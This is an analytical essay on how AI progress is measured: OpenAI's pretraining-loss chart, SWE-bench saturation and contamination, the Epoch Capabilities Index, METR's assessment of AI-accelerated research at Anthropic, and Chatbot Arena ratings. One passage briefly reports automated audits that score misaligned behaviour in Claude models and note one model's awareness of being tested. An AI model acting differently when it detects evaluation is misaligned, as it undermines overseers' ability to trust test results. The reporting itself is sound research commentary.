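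Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, but still wants to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would settle the matter only if it also showed which models shared a training method. Kaplan says that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, so total training compute is a much poorer guide to a model's ability than loss is. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single run. Such a developer's models would appear on the plot with lower and lower loss at nearly the same compute, which would not be evidence for or against a stall in scaling.

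A flat loss curve can also hide progress on cost. A company that finds a better method can use it to lower its loss or to match its current loss with a smaller model that is cheaper to run. If it chooses the cheaper model each time, its loss will stay level for years while its pretraining improves.

### Whether the 2026 break is real

OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, but a bigger problem is probably that the text is all code from one company. Sampling noise matters less because OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unlucky selection would affect them all alike. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the dull choices that still produce gains in pretraining. A developer that raises this share will probably get a lower loss on code, even if its model predicts novels and news reports no better than before. Losses on several other kinds of text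 would show whether this happened in 2026.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. OpenAI switched from cl100k to the newer o200k with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, each of which carries more information and is harder to predict. If, for example, it cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 per old token, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91, although the chart shows almost none. The switch couldn't produce a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

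The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the shape of the whole graph is an artifact of measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

gw (2026) accepts that the break is real but disputes its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that public information already explains most of the jump. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before Spud. In gw's account, fixing this problem let the company apply its accumulated improvements together and use computing power that had gone unused for pretraining. The timing also fits, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four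 months, and gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't call the explanation certain, but says that any rival account should have to beat it and that METR was wrong to leave it out.

Anthropic's steadier curve supports gw's account, since a company whose pretraining never stalled has no backlog to release. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.041 a year on average. If gw is right that the steep fall of 2026 was a backlog clearing, the rate should drop back towards that average. If research has become faster, the rate should stay at its 2026 level or increase. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

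Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra if loss fell by 0.156 a year, or a year and a half after it if loss fell by 0.041 a year. The unreleased model is already at 0.732, which favours the faster rate, although it could be the last of the backlog.

### Why capability did not follow the loss

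Capability indexes show no break in early 2026 that matches the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. METR had reason to expect a matching break, since a base model's loss probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence.

GPT-4o and o3 are the simplest case in which the two measures diverge. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a best guess at how OpenAI's models derive from one another. Every model starts from a base model, and around 2023 or 2024 OpenAI began giving existing base models extra training in reasoning, using both reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data. If o1 and o3 came from base models much like GPT-4o's, their losses had to be nearly the same as GPT-4o's, because OpenAI's chart shows the loss of the base model, before any reasoning training.

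Reasoning at the time of use also doesn't lower the loss. In the earlier example, the model has to predict "count" immediately, without first writing about what the program is for. On a mathematics exam, it can write out its reasoning before answering, which improves its score.

The same thing happened at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Even in 2026, when both measures were improving, they didn't improve in a fixed ratio. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose by 4.7 points and the loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.2 to the unreleased November model, the index rose by 6.9 points and the loss fell by 0.012. The index gain per unit of loss reduction was therefore about four times as large in the first step as in the second.

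Rescaling the loss would not separate GPT-4o from o1, because their losses are equal and would stay equal on any scale. Loss is also limited as a forecast of abilities. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked about OpenAI's chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

On 5 December 2026, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the missing break, which Techkoll describes. They think models differ in a second respect, namely how effectively they use additional output tokens, which include the text of their reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between the two factors has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. The ECI and METR's own capability index both let models use output tokens flexibly, so both reflect the combined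 effect. With invented numbers, the arithmetic could look like this:

| Index points gained in a year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From a better base model | 1 | 10 |
| From better use of output tokens | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

The loss would show a sharp break between the two years, and the index would show none.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its research reports. One way to test it would be to make models answer without written reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should have jumped in 2026 along with the loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI found its models could complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, which is some evidence for the hypothesis.

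nostalgebraist (2024) splits the ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page whose entry on this subject dates from late 2026. The overall frontier sped up in 2024 because of OpenAI, whose rate roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, the trend in the index changes when a company learns to train for reasoning, while the trend in loss changes when it gets better at pretraining, which can happen years earlier or later.

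### If loss becomes a limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss suits this purpose because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as quickly as benchmarks do. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

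Kaplan, who values loss as a research tool, objects to using it alone as a limit. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model. Developers could also make their losses look worse without weakening the finished product, by changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) declines towards the end of a run, adding other training objectives, or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. They would lose little by doing so, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a capability index look worse is harder, because the developer would have to sell an inferior product or lie about it.

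Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, a combination he considers more dangerous. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested.

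All of this would make loss a worse guide to whether pretraining has stalled. Under a cap, developers would have reason to report a high loss and to seek gains elsewhere. Both would flatten the published curves, as would deliberate delays. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Anthropic's curve is flat for part of 2027, that postponement will be one of the first explanations to check.

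## Benchmark scores and combined indexes

Benchmarks measure the finished model, including any gains from reinforcement learning and from reasoning at the time of use, so they are the natural measure for claims about what AI can do. For example, scores on a set of hard mathematics problems can distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, while pretraining loss can't. But benchmark scores can stay flat while models improve, or rise without any improvement in the models.

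### The history of one test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI published it in August 2024, when GPT-4o solved about a third of the problems. The table lists later Anthropic models, with each model's ECI and the score Anthropic reported for it.

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 49.0% | 134.3 |
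| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5% | 143.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% | 155.0 |

Judged by this test alone, Anthropic's progress fell from 23.5 points in seven months to 8.4 points in six months, and then to zero. But the ECI rose five points between the last two models, more than four months of progress at the index's recent rate.

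The benchmark had saturated well below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI's reviewers had examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found that nearly 60% had faulty tests, which rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that wrote only correct fixes might still have scored around 84%.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. The problems come from public code, and so do the official fixes, some of which the leading models could reproduce from memory. If a model has memorised a share m of the questions and can solve a share s of the rest, then

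score = m + (1 − m) × s

With s fixed at 50%, raising m from 0 to 20% lifts the score from 50% to 60% without any gain in skill. A model that has memorised the official fixes can even score above the ceiling that faulty tests impose, because the official fix passes a test that wrongly rejects every other correct fix. This makes the 93.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 hard to interpret, although Anthropic said the model kept its lead over Opus 4.6 after the company removed problems that showed signs of memorisation.

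Targeted training is harder to spot because no test questions have leaked. A developer can write thousands of practice problems in the style of a test and reward the model for solving them. The model does get better at such problems, but its score becomes less useful for predicting how well it does other kinds of work.

Harder tests give scores room to rise again. When the company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, GPT-5 solved about 23% of its problems, against about 75% on SWE-bench Verified. The model was the same, so the lower score was not evidence of a slowdown, and later gains could show up again. Such tests are getting harder to find. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

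### How the ECI joins tests together

If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores can link the two. The ECI does this for many tests at once. It covered nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, with patchier coverage of smaller models. Its formula comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and intelligence tests:

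score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

To get from a score s back to a capability, rearrange the formula:

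C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. Model A scores 60% and model B scores 90%.

- For model A, ln(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.0, so its capability is 147.
- For model B, ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.20. Dividing by 0.2 gives 11.0, so its capability is 156.

The gap is nine points. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, the formula predicts that A will score 17% and B 55%. If their real scores are far from these predictions, at least one of the assumed numbers is wrong.

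Nobody knows these numbers beforehand, so Epoch AI's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce a large, incomplete table of scores. The fit determines only how far apart the models are, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

The formula partly corrects for saturation. On the invented benchmark, going from 90% to 98% adds 8.5 index points, almost as much as going from 60% to 90%. But the formula also magnifies errors at high scores. One extra percentage point adds 0.2 index points in the middle of the range and 3.5 between 98% and 99%, so a few faulty questions on a nearly saturated test can affect the index a lot. The index still needs a supply of hard new benchmarks.

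### Six points a year, then fourteen

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the models that set a new ECI record on release, using data from 1 September 2026. The line for models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and rises by 14 points a year.

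The second line reaches 168 when extended to 12 November 2026, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record runs from 164.5 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter, the Epoch Brief, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If progress had stayed on the line, only about one record in twenty should land above the interval. One score at the interval's upper edge suggests that progress has become faster than 14 points a year, but doesn't prove it.

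A single season of the ECI is close to useless for judging whether progress has stalled or sped up, because companies release models in clumps, so records come in clumps too. On 1 September, the index could have been used to argue that progress had stalled. No public model had beaten the 162.5 that Fable 5 scored in June, while the trend line had climbed to 165. By mid-November, the record was 11.5 points higher than in June. That gain took five months, but would take about ten at the usual rate.

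The starting date matters too. An older Epoch AI table gives a score of 110 to Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model from January 2022, and about 126 to GPT-4, released just under fourteen months later. The best score was also rising by about 14 points a year before GPT-4, so the 2024 break might be a return to an earlier pace after a slow spell. The evidence is thin, because Megatron-Turing's uncertainty range runs from 94 to 127. But this possibility is a good reason to distrust any claim, based on a chart that starts in March 2023, that AI is improving faster than ever.

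### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

It is easy to find a bend in a chart after looking at it. To guard against this, in its April 2026 study Epoch AI fitted curves to early data and checked their predictions against later results.

It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each metric. The first was a single straight line, which represents constant progress. The second used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the third allowed one bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five got steadily steeper, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

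For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed over the following months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the process until they ran out of data. They had chosen in advance to use the six-month prediction error as the main test. They also prepared the data in four different ways, partly to make sure that a burst of releases didn't look like faster progress. Finally, they dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

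Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four metrics, while a single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual metrics, so it isn't possible to get a precise rate of growth from the study.

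This is better evidence than a line drawn by eye, but it still relies partly on hindsight. Although the predictions used only earlier data, the researchers chose the curves in 2026. Nobody in June 2024 would have fitted a separate trend line for reasoning models, which didn't exist yet.

The three metrics on which progress sped up all focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

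Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test, but this only weakly supports that warning because there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate break reliably. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. The obvious next step is to run the same analysis on tasks such as writing or giving advice, but there are too few benchmarks on which neither GPT-4 nor the latest models score close to zero or full marks.

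### Could the scale have produced the break?

The logistic curve is a convention. Statisticians often use the normal curve, the familiar bell shape added up from left to right, for the same purpose, and it can fit test data about as well. Earlier, an imaginary model scored 50%, 80% and 95% in three successive years. The two curves turn those scores into different gains:

| Score | Capability, logistic curve | Gain | Capability, normal curve | Gain |
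|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | | 0 | |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.80 |

Progress sped up by 12% with the logistic curve but slowed by 5% with the normal curve, so the ECI can't reliably detect a change of that size. At the 2024 break, the rate more than doubled, and swapping one standard curve for the other could hardly produce a change that large. The index also assumes that all benchmarks follow the same curve apart from their difficulty and slope, which is only roughly true.

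The choice of curve matters more for claims about the shape of progress. Each additional ECI point multiplies the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a constant. With the slope of 0.2 used above, 14 points multiply the odds by about 16. A straight line on the index is therefore exponential growth in the odds. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky's conclusion that the trend "is linear, not exponential", but the data can't show which description is right.

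Kedrosky also finds that the best model's lead over the 90th-percentile model has shrunk from 26% to 6%. Those percentages depend on where Epoch AI set the zero point of its scale. A nine-point lead over a model at 150 is 6%, but if Epoch AI had set its two reference models 100 points lower, at 30 and 50, the same lead would be 18%. The lead may well have shrunk, but it should be stated in points.

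A more serious objection is that the index may be treating different mixtures of abilities as one capability. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, and these may measure a different mixture from older ones. They also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The steeper slopes are not a problem on their own, because the formula estimates each benchmark's slope.

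Suppose language ability improves by 6 points a year throughout, while reasoning improves by 6 points a year until 2024 and by 16 afterwards. An index that weights them equally speeds up from 6 to 11 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to 80% after 2024, the index speeds up to 14 points a year instead. The extra 3 points come from the change in the tests, and the rest of the acceleration comes from faster progress in reasoning.

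I don't think the published data can rule this out.

WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that tests a fixed mixture of abilities, shows no acceleration, as the objection predicts. METR's task collection, like the ECI, combines easier and harder sets of tasks, so its agreement with the ECI is weaker support than it seems. However, o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o on mathematics and physics exams, and reweighting an index cannot explain a gain on a single exam. The most likely explanation is that progress in reasoning sped up sharply in 2024 and that the ECI overstates how far the speed-up extended to other abilities.

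### One frontier, several companies

The frontier line follows whichever company is ahead, so its slope can change when a different company takes the lead. In nostalgebraist's split of the index by company, OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024, which put OpenAI at the frontier for a while, and Anthropic's began rising faster in late 2025, which let Anthropic catch up. If both accelerations had applied to the whole industry, the frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but it is moving more slowly than that.

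The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough check:

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, without reasoning | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 5.8 |
| OpenAI, with reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 12.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13.5 |
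| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22.4 |

Anthropic's rate barely changed between 2024 and most of 2025, as nostalgebraist says. The later acceleration is less certain because it depends on the last model, Fable 5. If the final row ended with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the rate would be 16.4 points a year instead of 22.4.

The cause of a trend break affects what we can infer from it about future progress. If a break comes from a company adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, each company gets it once, and a third break would need a new cause. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's break to AI agents helping with its research, which could keep increasing the rate of progress. nostalgebraist points out that nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's similar break in 2024, when agents were not yet good enough to help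 with research.

### Scores that move after the fact

Epoch AI re-estimates its whole index every time it adds benchmarks or results, so old scores shift. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the older table, but GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1 in the September 2026 table. Shifts of one or two points equal a month or two of progress at the recent rate. They are small compared with the 28 points the frontier gains over two years, but they can reverse a claim about which model is ahead or about one quarter's progress. The 90% interval for Fable 5 is wider than these shifts, running from 159.3 to 165.8, or more than five months of progress.

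Changing the benchmarks altogether makes a bigger difference. Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, called AECI, uses the same method with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The two indexes roughly agree on models from 2024 and early 2025 but diverge on later ones. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, the AECI rose by 29.4 points, over 40% more than the 20.7-point rise in Epoch AI's index. As a possible explanation, Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding by agents and Epoch AI's more mathematics.

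### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from the AECI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

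Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. nostalgebraist's account suggests a third reason, which is that OpenAI had already sped up the industry as a whole in 2024, so the earlier baseline rate is higher for the industry than for Anthropic alone.

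Readers can't check much of the rest. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It describes the missing evidence in general terms and says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR is more tentative in estimating that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's explanation of how the break began could therefore still be right.

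Estimates of the increase in effective research labour depend heavily on the measured size of the speed-up in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if progress has doubled without faster growth in compute, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. She then assumes that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so effective labour must have increased by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Squaring magnifies any error in the index. On similar assumptions, a speed-up of 1.4 would require only about three times the labour.

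Critics have also asked whether Anthropic's progress sped up or jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a single jump, but the unreleased models in METR's data could not. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well.

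Newer scores help separate these possibilities. METR's recent trend is 29 points a year on the AECI, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 both came after the jump, five months apart. Over those months, a return to the old rate would have added about 6 points, dprkay's slope about 10, and METR's trend about 12. The actual gain was 9.5 points, from 169.9 to 179.4, closest to dprkay's slope.

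Unreleased models again suggest faster progress. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) cites the score of 186.3 that Kaplan reported in December for an internal model, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At METR's rate, that gap is nearly three months of progress, which anyone judging Anthropic by its public models would have missed.

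## Crowdsourced preference ratings

Benchmarks need checkable answers, but much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a condolence letter, has none. Most people can still say which of two letters they prefer. Chatbot Arena, a public website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, collects such preferences. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the site when it had gathered about 240,000 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard drew on 9.2 million votes and covered 427 models (Arena, 2026).

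A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models picked by the site. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so visitors can't favor a model because of its reputation.

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

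P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 in 75% of votes, because 3 is 75% of their combined strength. Arena's software calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes together. Two models can be compared without ever being matched directly, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

Arena publishes the strengths on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a rating is 400 × log₁₀(π) plus a constant. For a model with a lead of d points, the first formula then becomes

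P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, d/400 is 0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 64%. Other leads work out as follows, counting a tie as half a win:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Each extra 100 Elo points between two models multiplies the higher-rated model's odds of winning a vote by 1.78, wherever the two models are on the scale. Elo is therefore an interval scale for winning votes, but not for ability, because equal gains in ability may not raise the odds of winning by the same factor.

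### Convergence and stagnation

A rating of 1,500 has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, because adding 100 points to every model would leave every predicted vote share unchanged. This makes it easy to misread a narrowing gap at the top. In the invented example below, the gap between first and tenth place shrinks from 70 points to 25 in two different ways. The last column gives the leader's expected share of votes against an unchanged older model rated 1,300.

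| | Leader | Tenth place | Gap | Leader against the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,400 | 1,330 | 70 | 64% |
| Rivals catch up | 1,500 | 1,475 | 25 | 76% |
| Leader stalls | 1,400 | 1,375 | 25 | 64% |

The second row is convergence and the third is stagnation at the top. Only the comparison with the old model tells them apart.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2025 AI Index, reported that the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models on Arena had fallen in a year from 11.9% to 5.4% (roughly 70 points). Scientific American correctly reported that models were improving quickly while no firm pulled ahead. Marc Andreessen had earlier conflated convergence with stagnation when he remarked on a shared ceiling.

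The 2026 edition shows that over the following year, rivals caught up with a leader that was still improving. According to Stanford HAI, the ratings of the top four companies' best models spanned about 97 points in the previous year's report and fewer than 25 in March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the top rating rose by 98 points.

The next table adds November's leader to Stanford HAI's figures.

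| Date | Leader | Rating | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | 1,322 | |
| February 2025 | o1 | 1,405 | 47 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 90 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 36 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in both March and November, so the scale seems to have held steady between those months. Someone arguing that scaling stalled in 2026 could cite the last row, where the leader's rate of improvement fell by more than half and voters should prefer November's best model to March's only 53% of the time. But eight months is a short period, and one strong release could change the rate considerably.

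People have also cited the ratings as evidence of progress. The investor Tom Tunguz pointed to a rise in the top rating from 1,287 to 1,339 in four months, though he conceded that such scores only "quantify the vibe". A 52-point gain means that voters would choose the newer model over the older one about 57% of the time, which is a real improvement but one that a user trying a few prompts could easily miss.

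### Where Arena and the ECI part ways

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had an Arena rating of 1,502, one point below Opus 4.6, which came out nine months earlier. On the ECI, Fable 5.2 scores 174 and Opus 4.6 scores 155. By Arena's ratings, Anthropic's models did not improve for most of 2026, but the 19-point gap on the ECI is equivalent to more than a year of ordinary progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which held the ECI record until Fable 5.2 came out, isn't in Arena's top fifteen.

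The same pattern appeared before 2026. GPT-4.5 ranks 96th on the November leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (113th) and o3 (119th), both released after it. The differences in rating are probably small, because dozens of models are rated close together in that part of the leaderboard. Still, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI puts o3 well ahead of GPT-4.5. Pretraining loss gives the same order as Arena's voters, perhaps because everyday chat depends more on knowledge and fluent writing than on long reasoning.

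Easy prompts explain part of the disagreement. If two models both give a good recipe for lentil soup, the vote is close to random. Suppose that 30% of prompts are hard enough to separate two models, and that the stronger model wins 80% of those and half of the rest. It then wins 59% overall, a lead of 63 rating points, compared with 241 on the hard prompts alone. If models improve until only 10% of prompts can separate the best two, and the stronger one still wins 80% of those, its overall lead falls to 21 points, although it is as far ahead on hard prompts as before.

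Arena has found signs of this itself. In November 2025 it introduced a category for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that they separate models more sharply. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters during the period covered by Singh's study (discussed below), which ruled out giving a model a long contract or a large program to work on.

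The ratings seem to compress the whole three years of progress. In the March 2026 figures, Opus 4.6 led the original GPT-4 by 181 points, which means voters would still have chosen GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. That share is quite believable for everyday questions, but hard to reconcile with the difference between the two models on difficult programming problems.

### Voters who became harder to please

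The "both are bad" button records whether either answer was good enough, rather than which one the voter preferred. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used it to test whether voters' standards change, drawing on 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

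To test whether harder questions explained the rise, the researchers controlled for language, subject and difficulty, and repeated the analysis on easy English prompts. The rise remained. It also appeared when they followed individual voters over time, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The records contain no prompt text, so a subtler change in the questions is still possible, but rising standards are the better explanation.

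The models on the site had improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would have won about 78% of votes against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes for "both are bad" was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so someone using that share to track users' satisfaction would have seen no progress in fifteen months.

Choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. This is a reason to trust Arena's ratings over complaints that chatbots have stopped improving or got worse, since a complaint compares an answer with what the user has come to expect.

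### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of the ratings, examined about 2 million votes and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

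Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good, because each score contains some luck. In a test of this effect, two identical copies of one model, submitted under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. The important disagreement is over how large the benefit is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the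 spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

The two copies allow a rough check. Their 95% intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a typical random error of about 11 points. With an error that size, the best of 27 equally good versions would score a little over 20 points too high on average. More votes reduce the error, which is why LMArena's figure is lower. Twenty points is nearly as much as the leader gained between March and November 2026. But if every leader's rating were inflated by the same amount, the gains from one leader to the next would still be correct, so private testing can create or hide a slowdown only if developers do more of it in some years than in others.

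Access to users' prompts is harder to dismiss as a source of bias. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. They then trained a small model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in its training mix:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
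| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

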